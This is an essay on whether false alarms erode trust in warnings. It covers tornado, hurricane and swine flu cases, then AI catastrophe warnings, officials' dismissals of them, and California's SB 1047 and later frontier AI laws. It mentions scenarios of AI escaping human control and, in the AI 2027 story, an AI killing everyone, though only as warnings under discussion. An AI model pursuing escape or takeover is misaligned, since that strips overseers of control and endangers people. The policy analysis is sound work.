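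*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports a different result, based on four online surveys from the summer of 2016. The surveys drew about 4,050 usable responses from 12 southeastern states, nearly 1,000 of them from people in mobile homes, which offer little protection. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, but the actual figure for their counties averaged 87% or 88%. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people had acted on a warning, and those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report acting. Respondents said they mainly felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it.

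### Why the tornado studies disagree

Differences in study design matter more to the disagreement than small samples, since the 2016 surveys were large enough to detect an effect of the size that Trainor and colleagues found. Trainor and colleagues asked about a particular storm while people still remembered it, but they worked in only 17 places, from small-town Oklahoma to the Bronx, which differ in much besides their false-alarm ratios. The storms also differed, from a false alarm in Denver to a violent tornado in Riley County, Kansas, and the analysis did not account for their strength. People who can see a violent storm coming have a better reason to shelter, whatever they think of the forecasters.

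Lim and colleagues covered many more counties, but relied on people's memories of warnings that might have been years old. Nearly all their respondents also lived where false alarms were frequent. For about 30% of them, every local tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. If people start to discount warnings when half are false, and their response then stays about the same, a survey of places where nearly nine in ten are false would miss the change.

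The surveys agree that people don't know the local false alarm ratio, which complicates the cry-wolf explanation. People might respond less to sirens after repeated false alarms without keeping count, but some unmeasured difference between counties could produce the same pattern. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their own result because it lacks corroboration. They also found that people who perceive more false alarms act more often, which may only mean that attentive people notice both the warnings and the errors. The studies make a moderate cry-wolf effect plausible, but they do not suggest that people stop listening altogether, since many still respond in places where most warnings are false.

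Reducing false alarms can also lead to shorter notice and more missed storms. As the National Weather Service tried to cut false alarms, the average notice before a tornado fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and length of notice affect casualties about equally, so trading one for the other would not reduce casualties. Trainor and colleagues cite research that linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the weather service.

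### Hurricane evacuations and a town siren

A false alarm that makes people evacuate for a hurricane costs them much more than one that sends them to the basement. In 1996 South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for hurricanes Bertha and Fran, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) describes a study that Dow and the geographer Susan Cutter began less than two weeks after Fran. They interviewed 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach at shop entrances. Of these, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, the stronger storm. Three quarters had made the same choice both times. When asked about the next hurricane, 21% said they would stay, but only a few of them gave the earlier false alarms as the reason.

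Residents named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source about twice as often as the governor's office. Among people who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% mentioned an official order. Dow interpreted this as a significant loss of credibility for officials, but the study included no interviews from before Bertha, so officials may have had little credibility already. In either case, residents still believed hurricanes were a threat. They relied more on storm tracks and wind speeds, which they could judge for themselves, than on officials' orders.

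In Carnation, Washington, a small town downstream of a dam, the evacuation siren went off repeatedly when nothing was wrong. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the mayor driving to the evacuation site each time and finding that nobody else had come. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The case is only an anecdote, but it suggests that false alarms do the most harm when a warning comes with no evidence that people can check.

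### Warnings with probabilities

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, psychologists at the University of Washington, tested false alarms in an experiment. They published it as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), and LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes it in full. They recruited 388 students and analysed the results of 354. Each student played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and not salting them cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

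A computer aid advised most of the students when to salt. It recommended salting once the chance of freezing reached 10% for some students, and 20%, 30% or 40% for others, which changed how often its advice proved unnecessary. Half of the advised students also saw the chance of freezing.

| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Share of its advice that was a false alarm | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 6) | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
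|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.3 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.6 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.7 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.8 | $1,042 | $997 |

Fewer false alarms slightly increased trust. Decisions also improved, except at the 40% threshold, perhaps because the aid had begun to miss freezing nights. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference. Giving students the probability improved their decisions at every threshold, and they followed the aid's advice more often. Even in the best case, more than half the advice was unnecessary, so the experiment did not test an accurate adviser, and students playing for small prizes may not behave like families deciding whether to leave home. Still, the experiment supports the idea that a false alarm reduces trust less when the forecaster was cautious than when the forecaster was confident.

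Probabilities had a drawback in an earlier version of the game. When the chance of freezing was between about 17% and 23%, salting was the better choice, but students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a predicted temperature. They apparently took a chance of around 20% as a reason not to salt. LeClerc suggests that warnings of rare, serious events might work better if they compared the risk with its usual level, but adds that such comparisons can make people overcautious. Anyone who warns of an unlikely disaster therefore has a choice between giving a probability, which will still be credible if the disaster doesn't happen, and making a confident claim, which may persuade more people now.

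### The swine flu programme of 1976

In 1976 American health officials confidently warned of a deadly flu epidemic. A new virus had infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, that winter and killed one. It resembled the virus that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. In March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget office that projections pointed to a million American deaths that year. President Ford was more careful in public, saying there was a "very real possibility" of an epidemic, but he asked Congress to pay for vaccinating everyone in the country. Congress provided $135 million within weeks. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who later reviewed the decision for the government, found that experts had privately put the chance of an epidemic between 2% and 20%. Officials had not asked them for a number before turning their advice into a national programme.

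Insurers then refused to cover the vaccine's makers, who would not supply it without protection from lawsuits. Congress hesitated to pass a bill granting that protection until a mysterious pneumonia killed about 30 people connected with an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Tests soon ruled out swine flu, but the scare helped the bill pass, and Ford signed it in August. Under the new law, people harmed by the vaccine had to sue the federal government instead of the manufacturer. The government could then recover the money from a negligent company.

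Vaccination began in October. The government suspended it in December because the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in roughly one extra person per 100,000 vaccinated. About 45 million people, a fifth of the population, had taken the vaccine by then, and the expected epidemic never occurred.

The incoming Carter administration dismissed the head of the Center for Disease Control, and newspapers called the swine flu vaccination programme a fiasco. The programme's effect on public trust is harder to establish. Only about half of Americans told Gallup in the late summer of 1976 that they intended to get the shot, so many were reluctant before anything had gone wrong. Trust in government had already been falling for a decade because of Vietnam and Watergate. In 1977 the new administration began a campaign to vaccinate children, and by the early 1980s more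 than 90% of children starting school had their shots, although state laws requiring vaccination were responsible for much of this.

When a different swine flu caused a real pandemic in 2009, Congress approved more than $7 billion about two months after the first American cases. Roughly a quarter of Americans took the vaccine, even though supplies arrived late. The 1976 false alarm evidently did not stop Congress from acting, but this is weak evidence on whether false alarms make legislators less willing to act on later warnings, because few members had served in 1976 and the virus was already spreading.

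The law had a clearer effect on later policy. It covered only the 1976 vaccine, and the government paid about $90 million on some 4,000 claims. In 2002, when officials feared a smallpox attack, Congress again made the federal government the defendant for injuries from a vaccine. A 2005 law went further by letting the health secretary shield the makers of emergency vaccines from most lawsuits and providing for a compensation fund. It protected the makers of the 2009 and Covid-19 vaccines. Congress did not simply reuse the 1976 text, and other disputes over vaccine injuries also influenced it, so the 1976 law was less of a ready-made framework than the French rule on automated decisions. Still, it gave Congress a precedent for solving a problem that came up again in each emergency, and the precedent was just as useful even though the emergency feared in 1976 never happened.

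### Experiments on AI forecasts

No published experiment appears to have reminded people of a failed AI forecast and then measured how they respond to a new one. The closest one tests whether the date in a forecast matters. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults a text about AI replacing workers in many professions. One group read that this would happen by 2026, another by 2030 and a third by 2060, while a fourth got no date (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025).

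The predicted dates barely changed support for retraining, a basic income or other government responses. The results on worry are less clear. UC Merced says in one place that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, and in another that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly, perhaps because it seemed more believable. If the second account is right, a near date may have weakened the message.

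Part of the reason may be that many people already expected rapid progress. In the Future of Life Institute's later poll, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49% thought AI as capable as human experts would arrive within two years. The institute campaigns for such regulation, so its figures need some caution. Also, Menon and Zhang tested only one short text about jobs, and a warning of catastrophe might have a different effect. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports an experiment with more than 10,000 people in which stories of future catastrophe did raise concern, though present harms such as bias and disinformation worried people more.

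On this evidence, campaigners gain little public support for new policies by attaching an early date to a warning, and they risk being proved wrong when the date passes. The experiments measured only the gain in support. To measure how failed forecasts affect responses to later warnings, researchers could tell half of a group of legislative staff about earlier AI forecasts that had failed, then show everyone the same new warning.

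The effect of a false alarm probably depends as much on which source loses trust as on how much trust is lost. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. People who trusted the government more were more likely to favour slowing or banning advanced AI, and people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. These are correlations, but if trust does affect support, an official warning that fails would reduce support for restrictions by lowering trust in government, while a company promise that fails would increase it by lowering trust in companies.

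### From householders to legislators

Trainor and colleagues found that people disagreed about what a false alarm was even for tornado warnings, which name a place and time and can be checked within the hour. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, while 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of those said forecasters lied. AI warnings leave far more room for disagreement because many give no date or describe a danger that nobody could observe directly until late. A believer can say the danger is still coming, while a sceptic can count the same warning as false.

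Legislators also remember too few AI warnings to learn what share are false alarms. One vivid failure can count for as much as a long record, which makes the swine flu programme a closer comparison than the tornado studies. The weather service has no competitor that profits when people ignore it, but AI companies that oppose a bill have a reason to remind legislators of every earlier warning that failed, and to make those warnings sound more certain and more widely shared than they were. Yale Brozen's account of the automation scare shows how easily past warnings can be exaggerated in this way without any lobbying.

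False alarms could affect legislators less or more than householders. Legislators have months to decide, and they can call witnesses and ask for test results, much as coastal residents looked at storm tracks instead of relying on the governor. But they are deciding for other people, and companies that bear the cost of a restrictive law will object to it, whereas no one lobbies against taking shelter. Many legislators also lack the knowledge to check a warning themselves, so they have to judge its source. In surveys in 2022 and 2023, many local policymakers in the United States said they felt underinformed about AI decisions.

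A small loss of trust can matter more in a legislature than in a town. If a false alarm leads 5% of households to ignore the next siren, the other 95% are as safe as before, but if it leads 5% of senators to dismiss the next warning, a bill that needed their votes can fail.

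## Warnings of AI catastrophe and how they were received

Since 2023, prominent researchers and company heads have warned that AI might kill huge numbers of people or escape human control. Critics often answer that AI alarmists have given false warnings before. Their usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI declined to release in full in February 2019, although OpenAI had not said the model could cause a catastrophe.

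### GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue almost any passage a user typed in, often plausibly for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one, citing "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news, spam and impersonation. It called this an experiment and admitted it might be the wrong decision. News outlets reported that the model might be too dangerous to release. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that people should perhaps stop having babies, since any new human could spread fake news.

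OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy. OpenAI reported that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's, and that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was early and somewhat overstated, but not baseless. Propagandists began using language models once better ones existed. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, though it thought AI had not increased their audience much. People who cite GPT-2 as a false alarm about catastrophe leave out that OpenAI warned of fake news and said it might be mistaken.

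### The letters of 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, but no company paused training.

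In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely.

Neither text gave a date, but Hinton said in 2023 that AI might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that cannot be proven wrong before 2043.

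Governments responded to the letters within months. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most powerful models. In October, President Biden ordered the makers of such models to share safety test results with federal officials. In November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration at a British summit that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's Democrats, held a closed forum on doomsday scenarios in December, but Congress passed no law on them. The letters were only part of the cause, since legislators and voters were also trying ChatGPT, and much of Biden's order dealt with fraud, privacy and discrimination.

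The backlash against "doomers", as critics call people who warn of AI catastrophe, began that autumn. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, published the week after Biden's order, argued that other people were exploiting those who sincerely feared extinction.

Some safety researchers worried that their warnings had caught on too early. One argued in 2023 that dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. The researcher expected that by 2028 the public would have seen AI's benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and that politicians who had spoken of extinction would look silly just as the danger was becoming real. The researcher advised colleagues to admit that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and to work with people who studied present harms such as bias, who would probably look right in the meantime. Others replied that AI would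 be so impressive by then that few people would remember 2023 as a false alarm. Sceptics of that reply thought impressive and useful AI would look harmless.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a story told almost month by month. A fictional company automates its programming in early 2027 and uses the AI programmers to speed up its research. By about the end of the year it has superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. In one ending the AI kills everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down in time, and a small committee ends up with enormous power.

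Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

The title of *AI 2027* made the forecast sound firmer than it was. Later in 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that the group's timelines were "longer than 2027 when we published" and had since lengthened a little, according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied, "bro what". Kokotajlo's median forecast, the date he thought equally likely to be too early or too late, had been 2028. Anyone who read only the title would have taken 2027 as the prediction, and legislative staff may well have done so.

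### The disappointment with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Altman had said that using it was like talking to "a PhD-level expert" in any subject and that it had made him feel useless. Many people expected a large step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do anything humans can. Instead they got a modest improvement, technical faults, and the sudden loss of older models they liked.

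Two days later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they assumed a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. In fact, he wrote, the leading models scored about the same on tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising (Marginal Revolution, *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). Fortune (2025) described the same argument applied to jobs. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that the race was very dynamic, "so this could change".

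Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote in a post that the idea of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted and criticized the post in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*.

Sacks had some evidence that a take-off had not already begun. But it could not refute *AI 2027*, which placed the take-off two years later and described the AI agents of 2025 as unreliable. Nor did it refute the 2023 letters, because they did not assume that one company would win, and the first had criticized the same competition that Sacks found reassuring.

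A single product was also a poor guide to how fast the field was moving. *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, written the following week for the newsletter Transformer, argued that nobody should have expected a leap because GPT-5 was not a much bigger model than its predecessors. GPT-5 was exactly on the existing upward trend in the length of software task that a model can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. Transformer also reported METR's warning that agents often wrote working code that nobody could use without further changes, so such measures may overstate how useful the models were.

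Within weeks of GPT-5's launch, Transformer predicted that policymakers would see less urgency in preparing for advanced AI. Mowshowitz went further in *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, writing that Washington was "rapidly deciding" that GPT-5 had failed and that AGI was no longer a worry. Neither named a legislator who had changed position. California's legislature passed the first major American AI safety law the month after the launch.

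White House advisers used OpenAI's broken promise against the company's critics. They could do so because the warnings and the promise shared an assumption about how fast AI was improving.

### The argument over dates

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues that advocates of short timelines hurt their own cause. By announcing that AGI was near, he writes, they gave AI companies free publicity, made them rich on an unkept promise, and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He suspects that this belief is one reason Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was so aggressive in early 2026, when Anthropic resisted military uses of its models. Marcus wants more work on AI safety and writes that even 10 or 20 years would not be long to prepare. He fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive".

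Some evidence supports the idea that warnings helped the companies. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning of AI extinction, had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up AGI, partly by helping DeepMind find funding. But that help came around 2010, when few investors took AGI seriously. By 2025 the companies had hundreds of millions of users to show investors and did not need warnings of catastrophe to persuade them. Marcus's explanation of Hegseth's behaviour is speculation, and the essay qualifies it with "perhaps".

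The charge of crying wolf also requires failed predictions, and critics have named few. The same essay quotes the writer Casey Mock as saying that nearly all the doomers' forecasts have been wrong, but the quoted passage gives no dated example. In late 2024, one supporter of AI safety asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false. No reply met the supporter's standard, but that standard was high, and fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic, saw the request.

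The replies did reveal a different kind of mistake. In 2023 a policy nonprofit proposed strict safety rules for models trained with as few as 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, when at least one such model was already free to download. This was a proposal, not a prediction, but legislators are unlikely to care much about the difference once thousands of such models are in harmless use. The same writer conceded that critics would have a fair case if nothing close to the predicted AI appeared within ten years.

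In November 2014 Musk wrote in an online comment that something seriously dangerous could happen with AI within five years, or "10 years at most". The ten years ended in November 2024 without the warning coming true. Two months later he was working in the White House, so the error did not end his political access, though he owed that access to his money and his support for Trump rather than to his views on AI.

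Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the forecasts are mostly irrelevant. Elmore argues that the risk has been high enough to justify a pause for years, and that a good proposal should work whether dangerous AI is two years away or ten. Elmore adds that dates frighten newcomers and invite opponents to quibble about the forecast. Other advocates disagree because timelines affect which president will make the main decisions, and so whether campaigners should focus on Republicans or Democrats. Timelines also help people judge whether a slow project, such as training new experts, will produce results in time. These uses mostly concern the movement's own planning, so advocates could keep making forecasts without making them central to their appeals to legislators.

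A related dispute is about when to ask for a pause. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that pressing for one too early may use up the chance to get one when AI is advancing fastest, which is a worry about regulatory fatigue. Elmore replies that political support grows when it is used, and that people will turn to a pause after an accident only if they have already heard of the idea. This is an argument for having a framework ready in advance. The history of AI doesn't settle the question, since no government has seriously tried a pause yet.

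Journalists found that few of the people who had issued the warnings had changed their minds. MIT Technology Review's "The AI doomers feel undeterred", from late 2025, drew on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety (its opening is reproduced in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*). Most had lengthened their timelines slightly, and the researcher Jeffrey Ladish said "Thank God we have more time". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said AGI would be enormously important even if it were 30 years away.

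Russell's statement is accurate for the 2023 letters but not for everyone who has warned about AI. In August 2025 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told The Atlantic that humanity was "two years away from something we could lose control over" (*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, 2025). The same article quotes Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, as saying "we've run out of time". The movement will have trouble persuading people that imminence is not essential while some of its best-known members emphasise it.

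### How the forecasts turned out

The lull that had encouraged Sacks and Krishnan lasted a few months. Krishnan was still writing in December 2025 that "timelines keep expanding". That month the AI Futures Project published a new model, in which Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it, was late 2029. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median up to mid-2028, and the next update moved it slightly earlier again.

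In November 2026 the group shortened its forecasts again. Each revision that year had moved the forecasts closer to the original scenario, in which a company automates its programmers in early 2027.

In October 2026, the AI writer Benjamin Todd concluded that most forecasts had been too slow, even though expected timelines had shortened greatly since ChatGPT's release. In the interviews that Obsolete reposted, Toner had said that people once expected AGI to take many decades, but that most now expected it in anywhere from a few years to 20 years.

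The forecasts for 2025 alone had been much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. So the official view in August 2025, that AI was advancing much more slowly than expected, was wrong even for that year. The FrontierMath results also make it hard to maintain Marcus's 2025 claim that language models struggled with reasoning, which was part of his case that timelines of two or three years did not "pass the sniff test".

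Fast progress does not prove that a catastrophe is coming, and most of the warnings that gave a date have not yet reached it. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) reported the newest warning, from Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote in September 2026 that the industry understood the risks and was going ahead anyway.

| Claim | Made by | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
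|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do something "seriously dangerous" | Musk, 2014 | 2019, or 2024 at most | Failed |
| Criminals and propagandists could misuse GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | None | No strong evidence in 2019; misuse of later models since |
| Training stronger models than GPT-4 is reckless | Pause letter, 2023 | None | Cannot fail by a date |
| AI could cause extinction | Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | None | Cannot fail by a date |
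| AI will become smarter than people | Hinton, 2023 | 2028 to 2043 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence, and perhaps extinction | *AI 2027*, 2025 | End of 2027; 2030 | Not yet due |
| AI that humans could lose control over | Tegmark, 2025 | August 2027 | Not yet due |
| AI out of control | Coxon, 2026 | Late 2027 | Not yet due |

By this count, the charge of crying wolf is premature, but it could soon become serious. Three of the dated warnings are for 2027. If AI does not get out of control that year, critics will have real examples of false alarms, and advocates who gave no date will probably be blamed too.

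A warning that something "could" happen by a date isn't strictly wrong if it doesn't happen, but listeners may forget the "could". Good Morning America's *Insiders' new AI warning* (2026) summarised Coxon's warning as saying that AI "could be out of control by late 2027". On CNN, Coxon told the anchor Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) treated this as a forecast and rejected it in the title of an essay, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. In the text, Marcus was fairer to Coxon, crediting him with revealing what people inside the companies think and defending him against false claims about his career.

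### Warnings as marketing

Some critics think the companies' warnings were never sincere. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* calls Altman's statements "AI panic marketing", citing his remark that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". A guest on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* suggested that companies talk of danger because it makes the technology seem more important, helps them recruit San Francisco engineers who already believe it, and may lead to rules that large companies can afford but small competitors cannot.

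These motives are plausible for a chief executive, and Altman's proposal for licences in 2023 would have suited OpenAI. They are much less plausible for Hinton, who gave up a job at Google, or for the academics who signed the letters. They also fit badly with Altman's statement in September 2026 that OpenAI would welcome a slower pace of development, reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). An offer to slow down if others do commits OpenAI to little, but it would be an unusual way to promote a product.

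A company's motive for giving a warning does not determine whether the warning is true, but a legislator who suspects marketing has good reason to ask for test results rather than rely on the company's word. Sellers of AI have also made predictions with deadlines, which are much easier to check. In April 2024 Musk, who by then owned an AI company, predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and it did not arrive. People who say that "AI hype" has failed before often lump such promises together with the warnings.

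### What officials said in 2026

Sacks's position hardly moved as AI progress sped up, though he and Krishnan should have changed their minds if they had doubted the warnings only because AI seemed slow. By August 2026 he had given up the title of AI czar, but he still advised Trump and co-hosted the "All-In" podcast. Criticism on that show led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to defend at length how the company talks about risk (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). In September Sacks told CBS that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Two days after that report, he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

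President Trump was blunter on September 14, when he called the warnings a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy", wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and told a conference by phone that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put the warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments.

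A week later Trump made the cry-wolf argument explicitly. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reported that he wrote that the people now predicting AI would kill everyone were the same ones who had said "We'll all be dead in twelve years because of Global Warming". He probably had in mind Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's January 2019 remark that the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change. Those 12 years last until 2031, and few of the scientists and executives who warn about AI had said anything similar. Politicians can therefore make the cry-wolf argument even when the people they are attacking have made no failed prediction, and AI advocates cannot prevent this by being careful with their own dates.

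Officials continued to dismiss the warnings even as their claims about AI's power reversed. In August 2025 Krishnan dismissed them on the grounds that powerful AI was not close. In September 2026 Trump dismissed them while promising that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". On September 29 he ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order followed a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

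The slow-progress argument was probably never the main reason for the conclusion, which stayed the same when the evidence changed. Other reasons were in place before *AI 2027* and GPT-5 came out. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the next month Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Trump and Vance also feared losing a race with China. Party politics added to the distrust. Dean Ball, who left the White House in August 2025, said in an interview quoted by Transformer that the Biden administration had seemed to treat safety advocates as "useful idiots" for a political agenda.

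The administration did act when it saw specific dangers. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on security risks from the most capable models. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, it provides for government assessment of new models and a 30-day security review before general release. On October 4, less than three weeks after calling the warnings a hoax, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The June order went further than consultation, which commits the government to little. Because the order dealt with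 what models could already do, officials could support it without accepting anyone's predicted date for superintelligence.

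## From a vetoed California bill to frontier AI laws

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a weaker one by the same legislator, and New York and Illinois then adopted most of its wording. This case is the most direct test of the idea of a ready-made framework, because the drafters of all three laws could draw on the failed bill. It is still a partial test, because the first law came just a year after the veto and enthusiasm for AI dipped only briefly in that time, after the release of GPT-5.

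### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the year after the open letters on AI risk. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and cost more than $100 million. No model released by then was known to be that large, so the bill, like the early driverless car laws, covered machines that companies had yet to build.

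The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that an AI committed with little human supervision.

Before training such a model, a company would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan precise enough for an outsider to check. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not have released one that posed an "unreasonable risk" of doing so. It would also have had to take "reasonable care", the standard courts apply in negligence cases. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Firms that rent out computing power would have had to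 identify customers who bought enough to train a covered model.

The attorney general could have sued offenders. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or threatened public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for a repeat offence. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating the computing threshold.

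### The veto

Opponents said the bill regulated speculative harms too early. Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that people were already trying to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the danger was "not science fiction at all". He was right that people were trying, but the dispute was over how much an AI model would help them, and in 2024 there was little evidence on that.

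SB 1047 passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said it ignored how people used a model and would have applied strict standards to even its most basic functions. He called AI "still in its infancy" and wanted rules based on evidence about where it was heading.

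JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) read the veto message as a finding that the bill was premature. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. Neither regulatory fatigue nor the cry-wolf effect fits that message. Newsom also recruited a group of AI experts the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), which a governor tired of the subject would be unlikely to do.

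Newsom's objection to regulating AI models by size cannot have been decisive, because the law he signed a year later kept the same computing threshold and reserved most duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The smaller, specialised models that had worried him remained outside it. His demand for evidence and his concern for the industry fit his later conduct better. The second concern was prominent in his veto message, which opened its argument with the figure that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

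Newsom had similarly reversed himself on crypto licensing, but only after FTX collapsed. No comparable AI disaster occurred between SB 1047 and its successor, so a disaster cannot explain why he changed his mind about AI.

### What survived

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from January 2027. The table compares SB 1047's main provisions with those laws and with Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in stages.

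| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
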